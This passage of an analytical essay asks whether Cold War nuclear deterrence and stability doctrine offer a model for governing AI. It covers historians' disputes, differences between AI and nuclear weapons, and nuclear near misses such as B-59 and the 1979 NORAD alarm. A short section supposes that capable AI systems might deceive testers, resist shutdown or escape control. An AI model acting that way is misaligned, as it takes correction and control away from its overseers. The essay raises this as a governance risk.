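Bernstein is most persuasive on motive. Wilson concedes that it is hard to say why Bethe and Garwin accepted the changes, but then suggests that they "seem to have calculated" the benefits. The charge of concealment fits Garwin poorly. In July 1969 he sent every US senator a three-page letter attacking Safeguard, in which he said he had contributed to the concepts behind it. Bernstein doubts that Garwin consulted for any outside defence contractor after about 1952. Bethe's financial ties to contractors are not in dispute, but Bernstein thinks Wilson too readily uses them to explain Bethe's views.

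Bernstein's reading of the 1965 report weakens Wilson's argument less than it may seem to. He suggests that the panel's eleven members disagreed, and gave the supporters of missile defence "a small slice of bread" (design work and continued research) when they wanted the whole loaf. The panel recommended development without deployment, whether it was protecting its funding or settling an argument.

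If the draft of the 1968 article endorsed Sentinel, the editor changed the authors' public position. If it endorsed only a light defence of missile silos, the authors could have held the same view throughout, and the editing merely sharpened it. Outsiders can't easily check, because six of the documents Wilson cited came from Bethe's papers, which the government has since closed on national security grounds. Bernstein has asked Wilson to put his copies online.

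In his doctoral dissertation, *Insiders and outsiders*, Wilson (2014) portrayed arms controllers as a mixture of both. They rallied with worried residents and criticised the Pentagon before Congress, while also using their connections at the White House. This account is easier to defend than one in which they served the weapons industry. Being an insider also had disadvantages. *Advice and Dissent*, the book that contains Primack and von Hippel's chapter, recounts that the Nixon administration refused to release a report on supersonic airliners by a panel that Garwin had led, and apparently misled a congressman about its conclusions.

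### What the superpowers did instead

Other scholars have examined whether governments followed the theory. According to what political scientists call the nuclear revolution, two countries that can destroy each other whatever happens have little reason to seek an advantage. Targeting the enemy's missiles would be pointless, because enough would always survive to retaliate.

In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that governments never felt that secure, because a second-strike force can become vulnerable as technology improves, and a government can't be sure how much surviving force is enough to deter a desperate enemy. In a 2017 article they calculated that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985, and about an 80% chance three decades later. If an attacker fired one such warhead at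 each of 100 silos, about 91 missiles would survive at the 1985 rate and about 20 at the later rate.

Brendan Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) argues that American officials in the later Cold War thought the nuclear balance could shift, and that they sometimes used arms control to compete. A limit on the number of missiles held back the Soviet Union, which was building them quickly, and left the United States free to improve accuracy, where it was ahead. In an earlier article, Green and Austin Long described American efforts to find and track the submarines and mobile missiles on which the Soviet second strike depended. Schelling had hoped that the US Navy would fail to find and track Soviet submarines.

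Gavin's essay supports the same conclusion. Nixon signed the 1972 treaties, but declassified records show that he wanted nuclear superiority and did not accept the core of the stability argument. The United States then spent enormous sums on weapons suited to striking Soviet forces, including the MX and Trident II missiles. Gavin thinks it did so mainly because of its allies. West Germany had agreed to do without nuclear weapons because the United States promised to defend it, and few Germans would have believed that promise if Washington had fully accepted that American cities were vulnerable to Soviet attack.

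These findings seem to conflict with Wilson's. If officials ignored stability doctrine, it can't have driven them to build weapons. In *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019), Gavin separates the intellectual, rhetorical, operational and presidential strands of American nuclear history, which helps to reconcile the two. The Trident II missile, for example, was hard to destroy because it was hidden in a submarine, so its supporters could truthfully call it stabilising in public. It was also accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos, and military planners valued it for that destabilising ability. If so, stability doctrine mainly gave supporters of the arms race a respectable way to defend it, and did less to cause it.

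### Copying a doctrine that nobody followed

During the Cold War, both sides could destroy each other, and at least one kept trying to escape that position. The rivalry therefore did not test stability doctrine, under which both governments choose to stay vulnerable, although people who want to apply the doctrine to AI usually assume it did. The absence of war is no evidence that two governments can be persuaded to make that choice.

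This matters a good deal for MAIM, which relies on AI projects staying open to sabotage. The closest American precedent is the ABM Treaty, which left American cities almost undefended. For the thirty years it lasted, the United States kept improving its ability to destroy the other side's missiles. The leading country in an AI agreement would probably do much the same.

A defender of the doctrine could reply that mutual vulnerability was a fact, whatever officials wanted. Even with accurate missiles and good submarine tracking, no American president could count on the country surviving a nuclear war unharmed. Perhaps that fact kept the peace, and the doctrine only described it. This reply is plausible, but it leaves AI planners with less to copy. Large arsenals and hidden submarines made both countries vulnerable without any agreement, whereas in AI somebody would first have to create the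 equivalent condition.

Gavin doubts that weapons were the decisive factor. The most dangerous dispute of the Cold War, over Berlin, eased in 1963, when the United States undertook to keep West Germany from getting the bomb and the Soviet Union stopped demanding changes in West Berlin. The United States was then far ahead in nuclear weapons, so the balance was unstable by the usual definition. Relations broke down in the later 1970s, after the two sides had reached rough parity and signed treaties to preserve it. This timing is hard to reconcile with the idea that a stable balance produces good relations, though it doesn't prove that parity did harm.

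### In defence of stability

The physicist and nuclear policy analyst James Acton has defended stability doctrine against critics on the left and the right. In *The Enduring Relevance of the Cold War*, Acton (2014) writes that no other idea inherited from the Cold War is maligned more often. Supporters of the doctrine generally advise the United States not to threaten the survival of Russian or Chinese nuclear forces. Americans often ignored that advice, but this does not make it less sensible, just as doctors' advice about smoking was good even when most people smoked.

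Because stability had no agreed definition, Acton proposed a narrow one in an earlier essay. Roughly, a nuclear relationship is stable if neither side feels it must change its forces for fear that the other will use nuclear weapons to escape something worse. This definition makes the word harder to use loosely, since it excludes most of the political tension that people also call instability. Wiesner's problem remains, because somebody still has to estimate what each government fears.

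Gavin's criticism, in an essay for a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable on Schelling, is also milder than Wilson's. In a podcast on the essay, he recalls that everyone treated stability as purely good, "like motherhood and apple pie", and that people looked at him as if he were crazy when he asked what it meant. But he credits Schelling with persuading governments that they could gain by negotiating limits (Texas National Security Review's *Understanding Schelling’s Nuclear Paradigms with Francis J. Gavin* (2026)). He complains that the theory was confused and got history wrong, but he does not allege corruption.

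Reviews of Wilson's book differ partly by how close the reviewer is to its subjects. Publishers Weekly's review of *Strange Stability* (2025) called the book "a sharp puncturing of Cold War mythology", while the angriest replies came from people who had known Bethe and Garwin. Von Hippel and Tom Garwin have a personal interest, but they also know things that a historian working from letters could miss.

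Some scientists don't fit Wilson's pattern. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (2026) presents three physicists' account of their own work for disarmament in the 1980s and 1990s. In 1986 a group of Americans, backed by an environmental charity, set up seismographs near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan with the help of the physicist Evgeny Velikhov. They wanted to show that governments could verify a test ban, and a test ban would have restricted weapons research. Participants tend to think well of what they did, but a project like this is not an example of development without deployment.

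An adviser with a financial interest can still be right. The decoys Bethe and Garwin described would have confused Sentinel's radars even if a contractor had been paying both men. Wilson's evidence about money is more relevant to the questions the advisers neglected. They studied in great detail how to protect missiles, but put much less effort into how two countries might safely stop developing new ones.

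Stability arguments can also work against the arms industry. In November 2026, Lamb and Grego used one in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* to oppose President Trump's missile shield, which would bring contractors a great deal of money. An occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which supports the shield, dismisses "destabilizing" as a dated Cold War notion. The industry's allies would be unlikely to want to drop the doctrine if all it did was serve weapons makers.

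### "Safety" and "alignment"

Wilson told the Harvard Gazette that he had "a hunch" that the old military complex still influenced policy, and he suspected that Silicon Valley was now supplying some of the most influential R&D elites. He added that many of the arrangements he had studied were secret at the time, so it could take a future historian to understand today's.

Matias suggests that "safety" and "alignment" may now serve the purpose that "stability" once did, because companies that define those words can steer public debate and government policy. He also finds something familiar in AI companies' claim that the only way to protect society from dangerous systems is to do more research on them. He wonders whether well-funded people who warn of an AI apocalypse are trying to recreate something like the military-industrial complex and its job security.

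"Safe" and "aligned" each have several meanings, as many useful words do. A company can call a chatbot safe because it refuses to explain how to make a bomb, while a researcher may mean that it would not resist being shut down. "Aligned" can mean obedient to the user, to the company or to some idea of human values. Matias's suspicion would be justified if people switched between meanings when it suited their employers, for instance if a company promised not to release a model that failed a certain test, then redefined the test after its next model failed.

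The effect of money is harder to judge. Suppose half of 100 prominent AI advisers earn income from AI companies, and 10 of those 50 favour a legal limit on how powerful a model anyone may train, compared with 25 of the other 50. Whether the money caused this gap depends on what the first group thought before they were paid. If 12 of them had already favoured a limit, the companies mostly chose people who already agreed with them, as Egeland and Pelopidas found that nuclear donors tend to do. If 24 had, the money probably changed minds. Telling these cases apart requires a record of who was paid, when, and what they had said earlier.

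| Evidence to collect | Would support the parallel | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Views before and after funding | Advisers drop support for limits once they are paid | Views stay the same, or become less favourable to the funder |
| Policies that advisers recommend | Tests, standards and more research, but no limit on development | Limits that would cost their funders money |
| Use of "safety" and "alignment" | The meaning shifts when a product would fail | Fixed tests that have stopped a product |
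| Disclosure | Important contracts come to light only later | Advisers publish their income and holdings in advance |

Wilson's advisers wanted research to continue, so someone who warns of extinction and asks for a larger research budget resembles them much more than someone who gives the same warning and asks for a halt to AI development. Matias applies the test to himself and admits that his call for independent evaluation of AI is also a financial argument, since he wants stable jobs for the people who would do it.

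The evidence from writers who have proposed Cold War models for AI is mixed so far. Charles Ferguson, who disclosed his AI investments, opposes a pause and doubts that any treaty could work, as the parallel predicts. Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which also fits the parallel because it would let most AI development continue. But the plan would expose the most advanced projects to inspection and sabotage, and it is hard to see what an AI company would gain from that.

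## The case that AI is too unlike nuclear weapons

Stability doctrine could have been right about missiles and still be a poor guide to AI. People who make this argument can accept that deterrence and arms control worked, but they attribute that success to what nuclear weapons are like.

The comparison has had powerful supporters. Klyman and Piliero, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), recall that Elon Musk said AI posed a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI version of the IAEA, and Sam Altman suggested an AI version of the commission that regulates American nuclear power plants.

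Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, that it has no scarce ingredient for governments to withhold, and that its strategic value rises gradually. Other critics point out that AI is privately owned, that the harm it does is hard to trace, and that it might disobey its owners.

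### Many uses and no obvious stopping point

Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and debates about it usually turn to nuclear weapons. Horowitz and Kahn, by contrast, expect AI to be mostly commercial. Even many of its military uses, such as software that helps officers make decisions, are not weapons. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), from Cambridge University's Bennett School, similarly criticizes the phrase "arms race" for presenting a source of economic growth as a contest that somebody has to lose.

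These civilian uses mean that governments have more to lose from restraint. In Schelling's model, a government that waits gives up only the chance of a surprise attack. A government that holds back AI may also give up new medicines, cheaper services and tax revenue every year, even if no crisis ever comes.

The usual reply is that limits need not cover all AI. A cap on the largest training runs would not affect software that reads hospital scans, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets countries run reactors. This approach works if useful and dangerous abilities come from different models, but often the same model has both. For example, a model that is very good at repairing software is likely to be good at breaking into it too.

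The point about gradual value is a stronger objection to the theory. Even one crude, old bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. Horowitz and Kahn cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as evidence of how much getting a first bomb matters. AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine, where the benefit depends on how well the technology performs. Schelling's imaginary country needed 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and could stop building once it was sure of having them. Nobody has identified an amount of AI that would let a country stop in the same way, so it is hard to say what arms-race stability would mean for AI.

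Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might resemble nuclear weapons if it gave its first owner a lasting advantage, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. This concession is important because many advocates of nuclear-style controls want them specifically for superintelligence.

But that doesn't make the Cold War a usable model. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States and still had time to build a force that could deter it. The second country to reach superintelligence might not have that time. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, shares the worry described earlier that a large lead in AI could undo a rival's second-strike capability, which would weaken the stability that nuclear deterrence now provides.

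### Whose finger is on the button

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) compares this power with that of Sam Altman at OpenAI or Dario Amodei at Anthropic, who decide when to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. A missile would kill people within half an hour, while the harm from releasing a model comes later, when other people misuse it on a large scale.

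Gibbons finds the analogy helpful here because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Members of Congress have introduced bills to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and according to polls, most Americans are uncomfortable with that power. Some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree.

Deterrence is harder to apply to AI that private companies develop. A threat against a government works only if the government controls whatever the threat is about. If China threatened the United States over a dangerous model, the president would have to make a private company stop work on it. Having more developers also means more chances for one to break an agreement. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of exceeding an agreed limit in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so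 is about 10% with two developers and about 40% with ten.

Governments can reply that companies operate only with their permission. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) reports that the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June. This is strong evidence that Washington can stop a company when it wants to, but weaker evidence that it controls companies day to day. Rasser thinks the government needs something milder than a shutdown, as his title indicates.

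In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks, and that the same was true of nuclear weapons. On this view, private ownership of AI is a reason to start with domestic law, because a president can't promise a rival something that American companies remain free to ignore.

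### Plutonium, chips and copies

Horowitz and Kahn describe the non-proliferation system as an export cartel, a group of suppliers who decide which countries may buy nuclear materials. A cartel works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. For bombs, that is plutonium or enriched uranium. The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates production and relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Yet smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of restricted Nvidia chips into China.

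Horowitz and Kahn also expect export controls to encourage substitutes. Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own chips, and better algorithms reduce the number needed. If freely available models slightly behind the best are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, controlling the most advanced chips will achieve even less. Controls may delay China's progress, but a government would still have to decide how to use that time.

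Their contrast with nuclear materials is too sharp, however. They treat plutonium and enriched uranium as scarce raw materials, but uranium ore is fairly common. The bottleneck was the industrial plant to enrich it or make plutonium, which few countries had, and that barrier weakened over time. Pakistan, for example, built its enrichment programme with centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck, and their supply chain is in some ways more concentrated.

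The comparison breaks down more completely once a model is trained. Soviet spies stole American bomb designs, but Soviet factories still had to produce the plutonium. Someone who steals a model has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it, far fewer than it took to train. Many companies also give models away or sell access to them. Gibbons quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay on the problems with the nuclear analogy, which says there is "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a widely usable technology, which its users can keep improving.

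Copying undermines two conditions of stability theory, because the number of actors can grow overnight and no rival can count what they have. Defenders of the analogy can answer that copies need hardware. A thief with a few dozen chips can't run a million AI agents, so governments could still limit how much AI anyone runs. Such limits would help against a rival state that needs AI on a huge scale, but much less against a small group that needs a model's advice only once, on how to make a biological weapon.

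### Measuring AI and tracing the harm

Cold War analysts assessed strategic stability using numbers they could at least estimate, such as how many warheads a missile carried and how accurate they were. AI has no comparable measure. Testers find the abilities they think to test for, and users may discover others months later or add tools that make a model more capable. An American planner who wanted to know whether Chinese AI could locate American submarines would learn little from its scores on a mathematics test.

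Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can get around the problem by constraining how frontier AI is developed and released, in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Checking what a company does is easier than measuring everything its model can do, and such checks might be enough for a treaty. But they would not reassure the planner worried about submarines. The approach therefore works better for arms control than for deterrence, which depends on what each side believes the other can do.

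To retaliate, a country also has to know who attacked it. Radar and satellites can usually show where a missile came from. Gibbons's list of possible AI harms includes biological weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, market manipulation and false information. These can be harder to trace, because the person responsible might live in one country, use a model made in a second and attack a third. Suppose an attacker expects to gain 20 from an attack and would lose 100 if the victim retaliated. The threat of retaliation deters him only if he thinks the chance of being identified is above 20%.

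Some of the harm from AI may have no single culprit. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* compares this harm to nuclear winter, the long cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause, rather than to nuclear war. The essay warns that equating AI with a sudden attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

Defenders of the Cold War model can fairly answer that nuclear strategists also faced the problem of identifying an attacker, since a third party could start a war between two others. Intelligence agencies have also traced many cyberattacks to the governments behind them. But deterrence between states is the wrong tool for gradual harm, or for harm by thousands of unconnected people. Rules on product safety, liability and access to dangerous models would be more useful, and governments can adopt them without deciding whether the Cold War is a good model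 for AI governance.

### When the weapon may not obey

Engineers who design nuclear weapons try to ensure that a weapon always works when the president orders its use and never works otherwise. They use coded locks, among other devices, to prevent unauthorised use. The system can fail, but its designers do not have to guard against a warhead that tries to get around its own lock.

Gibbons lists safety, command and control, and the "Manhattan Project" label as three neglected parts of the nuclear comparison. AI differs greatly from nuclear weapons on safety. An AI agent may take thousands of steps that nobody has individually approved, and developers cannot reliably confirm that it will follow their wishes in every situation. A sufficiently capable system might deceive its testers or resist being shut down.

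Deterrence assumes that the people who receive a threat can decide what happens next. But a president who wants the country to survive may still be unable to stop an AI system that has escaped control. Schelling's model includes P, the chance of an attack that nobody sensible wanted, which could cover this risk. However, Schelling took P as given, whereas the risk of losing control may grow as the two sides race to build more capable systems.

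A danger that threatens both rivals could also make them more willing to cooperate. Neither the United States nor China would benefit if the other lost control of a superintelligence, just as neither superpower in the Cold War wanted the other to launch a missile by accident. Their interests may even be closer than the superpowers' were, since a government can use the threat of nuclear war to get its way but can hardly threaten to lose control of its own AI without frightening its own citizens. But this depends on both governments believing in the danger, because one that thinks its engineers can control the system will see only the advantage of building it first.

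### "The next Manhattan Project"

American officials prefer to compare AI with the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Besides the congressional commission that called for a similar programme in 2024, Gibbons cites the energy secretary, Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. His department later wrote on X that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN", as quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*.

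These statements have little to do with stability. The Manhattan Project came before arms control, the hotline and deterrence between nuclear powers, and it aimed to build a weapon before Germany did. Gibbons wants to give the US government time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, but a label borrowed from a wartime race suggests that there is no time to spare.

The Manhattan Project is also a less encouraging precedent than the slogan suggests, because it shows that a race can continue after the original reason for it has gone. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project, but nearly everyone else carried on, and the United States used the weapon against Japan. The National Interest (2025) makes a different criticism, that the American government is enamoured of the comparison while China is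 actually applying the project's lessons to AI.

The Manhattan Project may still explain why people build things they fear. In *Why would anyone build it?*, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita (2026) searched Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb for the reasons the bomb's makers gave, and found them "eerily similar" to arguments from AI developers today. He concludes that superintelligence will very probably be built if it is technically feasible. One case can't support such a confident forecast, but the comparison of motives holds despite the technical differences, because a scientist who thinks somebody worse will get there first can reason the same way about either technology.

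### Why the comparison is comforting

The economic historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, suspects that people turn to historical comparisons because they already know how the story ends. People who warn of a new fascism or speak of a nuclear arms race know that fascism lost and that governments managed the arms race, which the West won in the usual telling. Tooze thinks the happy ending is more consoling because they seldom spell it out. They talk much more about the Manhattan Project than about Hiroshima. As a result, they underestimate how new the present situation may be.

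Tooze developed the argument in an essay for the Financial Times (2026). President Trump's White House had linked the Genesis Mission, its programme for using AI in science, to the Manhattan Project. Tooze thinks the link was meant to sound both urgent and reassuring. He says the comparison is wrong even about the scale of the danger, because the first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not civilisation. Destroying civilisation became possible only with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s.

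For Tooze, the main difference is economic. The American state paid for the nuclear arms race, which cost $5.5 trillion. Private contractors took much of the money and worked hard to keep Washington alarmed, but the government was in charge. AI came out of private companies that made search engines and sold advertising. They first paid for it with their own cash, then turned to Wall Street as the race became more expensive. Tooze writes that "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" now drive technologies that threaten the world.

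AI companies' commercial interests also affect whom the public believes. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risk and asked for regulation, many people immediately suspected them of trying to protect their market position. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of big technology companies, thinks that talk of an arms race also helps the companies by making any restraint on them look unpatriotic. In a separate analysis, it calls the supposed race with China "a critical asset" for American AI firms because the race wins them government support.

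Tooze reports a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. Investors could hardly have reacted to the end of a secret project, but the risk of a crash is a real obstacle to restraint in AI. In the earlier example of deterrence by sabotage, a 90% chance of detection made racing worth 30.7 and holding back worth 50. If holding back also caused a crash that lowered the government's payoff by 20, holding back would be worth only 30, and the government would race again.

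Tooze's argument has two weak points. First, dependence on investors could make an AI race easier to stop, because shareholders may be less patient than Congress, which paid for nuclear weapons for half a century without expecting a profit. Second, the comparison is reassuring only to people who believe the Cold War was well managed. Someone who thinks the world survived by luck can use the same comparison as a warning.

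### What an imperfect analogy is good for

Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, defends the comparison without denying the differences. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and sorted them into four areas:

- **The early years of a new technology.** Toby Ord found that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its security. He concluded that AI developers should not leave safety work until the last moment and count on secrecy to protect their lead.
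- **International security.** Stafford and colleagues combined features of arms races and patent races in a model. In it, spending on safety could increase the danger by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.
- **International institutions and treaties.** Many authors discuss an "IAEA for AI", but most of them also stress its limits.
- **Domestic safety rules.** Several authors want AI developers to prove in advance that certain risks are below a set level, as operators of nuclear plants must.

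Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even if nobody could copy the original policy. The analogy supplies concepts, such as deterrence and stability, that help people describe how a new rivalry differs from the old one. It also offers warnings, such as the failure of the American plan of 1946, which Soviet leaders saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Because serious people once proposed that plan, equally radical ideas are easier to discuss today. And if a policy worked for nuclear weapons but would fail for AI, finding out why is useful in itself.

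This is persuasive, but the review can't show that the nuclear comparison is more useful than others. Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI or that didn't study a nuclear case closely, so her sample favours people who had found something to learn. The review also includes material that isn't about the Cold War, such as the rules for nuclear power plants, which would be worth studying even if the superpowers hadn't been rivals.

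Hatz disagrees with Horowitz and Kahn less than it first appears, because they mainly attack the idea of copying the non-proliferation system. They do think that working on an IAEA for AI takes time away from better models for governing AI, such as the agencies that set standards for medicines, aviation and telecommunications. Those agencies are good precedents for making AI reliable, but they are less helpful when a country wants to stay ahead of its rivals, because governments don't gain an advantage over each other by making airliners less safe.

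The RAND researcher Michael Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, avoids choosing a single precedent. He compares AI with four technologies and says the best model depends on how AI develops:

- Nuclear governance suits AI that is very dangerous, expensive to acquire and use, and dependent on physical equipment that inspectors can monitor.
- The looser governance of the internet suits AI that poses little risk.
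- Genetic engineering is the better guide if AI is dangerous but widely accessible. In the 1970s biologists paused some experiments until they had agreed on safety rules.
- Encryption is a precedent to treat with caution. The US government restricted exports of strong encryption software in the 1990s, but the software spread anyway.

Across the four cases, Vermeer finds that successful governance needs shared norms and cooperation between governments and companies, and that physical things are much easier to control than information.

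One AI model can fit several of these descriptions at different times. While a company is training it on tens of thousands of chips, it resembles a nuclear project. Once someone publishes a model with similar abilities, it is closer to encryption software. Nuclear-style controls could therefore delay a dangerous ability without containing it permanently. The delay may be very valuable if governments use it to repair vulnerable software or prepare for new diseases, but it falls short of the goal of the non-proliferation system.

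### Condition by condition

Some Cold War measures need far fewer of the conditions for stability than others. A hotline needs little more than two governments that want to talk and know what their own side is doing. A treaty also needs something to count, and deterrence needs nearly all the conditions in the table.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | AI at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Mostly met: two superpowers, nine nuclear states today | Partly: two leading countries, but several companies and many users of free models |
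| Rivals can count what matters | Mostly met for launchers, less so for warheads | Partly for chips and data centres, hardly at all for algorithms and copies |
| The victim can identify the attacker | Mostly met for missiles | Often not met for cyberattacks or misuse by individuals |
| Each side can have enough | Met in theory, though the superpowers kept competing | Not met: nobody knows what would be enough |
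| Retaliation is nearly certain | Mostly met once submarines carried missiles | Not met by AI itself, though nuclear retaliation remains possible |
| Governments control the technology | Mostly met, apart from accidents | Partly: governments can shut companies down, but nobody can guarantee that a model will obey |
| Leaders prefer survival to victory | Apparently met | Probably met, but leaders disagree about whether racing endangers survival |

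## Whether deterrence or luck prevented nuclear war

The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, but that is a reason to copy its methods only if they prevented one. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a study for the British think tank Chatham House, lists thirteen incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which, by its account, governments came close to using nuclear weapons. It concludes that the world has been lucky, and that individuals several times prevented disaster, often by ignoring their instructions.

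In a later paper, *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, the study's co-author Benoît Pelopidas (2020) complains that political and military leaders have long admitted the role of luck while scholars have failed to account for it. Roughly, he calls an escape lucky if the controls on nuclear weapons had nothing to do with it, or if it happened only because a control failed. It is luck if nobody acts on a false alarm because a telephone is broken, but not if a second radar exposes the error. Four well-known incidents look quite different by this test.

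### The submarine B-59

Four Soviet submarines left for Cuba on October 1, 1962, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. The Americans hunting them did not know about the torpedoes. On the night of October 27, one of the submarines, B-59, had to surface among American warships because its batteries were exhausted. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was on board and later described planes passing 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, more than 300 shells fired around the boat, and searchlights. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, was half blinded when he came up.

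The National Security Archive reconstructs the next minutes mainly from an interview with Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines. Savitsky thought war had begun. He ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking, and called him back. The torpedo order never reached the officer in charge of the weapon.

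Ketov was not there. Vadim Orlov, who ran B-59's radio intercept unit, gave a different account, published in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002). In Orlov's account, the submarine was still under water when Savitsky shouted that they would sink the Americans and die doing it. Savitsky then calmed down and decided to surface after consulting Arkhipov and the political officer. Neither Ketov nor Orlov describes the vote found in popular retellings, in which Arkhipov alone refuses to fire. Arkhipov avoided the question in his only public statement, in 1997. He said just that a captain in that position might have dived at once and assumed he was at war.

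In both accounts, Savitsky wanted to use the torpedo and Arkhipov helped to stop him. Arkhipov's presence was partly a safeguard, since a second senior officer can correct a frightened captain. But he was on only one of the four submarines, and in Ketov's version it also mattered that somebody was in the way. It is less certain that firing would have led to a general nuclear war, because the torpedo would have destroyed ships at sea and Kennedy would still have had to decide how to respond.

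On the submarine B-59, a blocked stairway happened to delay a mistaken order. If rival governments let AI agents defend their data centres or sabotage each other's, no such accident would slow a mistaken order, and it could take effect before anyone noticed the mistake. The governments would have to build in a delay deliberately.

### The test software at NORAD

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, falsely showed a huge Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software that simulated an attack, for testing NORAD's computers, had somehow got into the live warning display. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* calls the usual explanation, that somebody loaded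 a training tape by mistake, a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact fault.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded the explanation that the defence secretary, Harold Brown, had written for President Carter. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Within a minute, officers at the bomber command and the Pentagon noticed that something was wrong. The radars were working normally but detected no missiles, and neither did the satellites that watch for launches. Officers declared the alarm false in less than six minutes, and nobody put American nuclear forces on higher alert. Brown told Carter that the system had corrected its own errors before they could spread.

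This is the best example for people who say that a near miss shows safeguards working. Two independent kinds of sensor contradicted a computer, and officers believed the sensors. But the National Security Archive has since published evidence that NORAD concluded, eight minutes after the warning, that an "attack was underway", which is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. There were three more false alarms in May and June 1980. In two of them, a faulty 46-cent chip apparently replaced zeros with 2s in routine messages, which then reported 2 missiles and later 200. Bomber crews started their engines in response.

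The most famous part of the 1979 alarm may have happened in 1980. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, recalled that a phone call woke him with a report of some 250 Soviet missiles, that a second call raised the number to 2,200, and that he came within a minute of calling the president. But notes that his military aide, William Odom, made at the time raise doubts about whether these calls took place on the night of the 1979 alarm.

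Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, examined such incidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He compared two theories of accidents. One holds that an organisation can run dangerous technology almost without failure if it has backups, trains its people well and learns from mistakes. The other, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that serious accidents will eventually happen if a system's parts interact in ways nobody foresees and faults spread faster than people can react. Sagan found that the history of American nuclear weapons fitted Perrow's theory better.

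A test set off the 1979 false alarm through software meant to make the warning system more reliable. A test had also caused a false alarm on October 28, 1962, during the Cuban crisis. A radar station in New Jersey reported a missile heading from Cuba to Florida because operators were running a test tape just as a satellite came over the horizon. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan thinks officials learn slowly because they would rather blame a cheap chip or a careless individual than the design of the system. He also points out that the 1979 alarm could have gone much worse if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

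His argument rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose a false alarm has to get past three safeguards, and each fails one time in 100. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million alarms. But if something such as wartime panic disables all three at once in one alarm out of 1,000, the risk that they all fail rises to about one in 1,000, and adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind hardly reduces it.

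Rivals in AI would have fewer independent sensors for checking a warning than the Cold War powers had, because outsiders can watch data centres but not algorithms. Radar could show that a reported missile attack was false, but it could not disprove a report that China was about to build a superintelligence.

### Petrov's five missiles

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm. Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* gives his reasons. He thought the Americans would start a war with a barrage, not five missiles. He did not trust the satellites, which were new. The ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, also showed nothing unusual.

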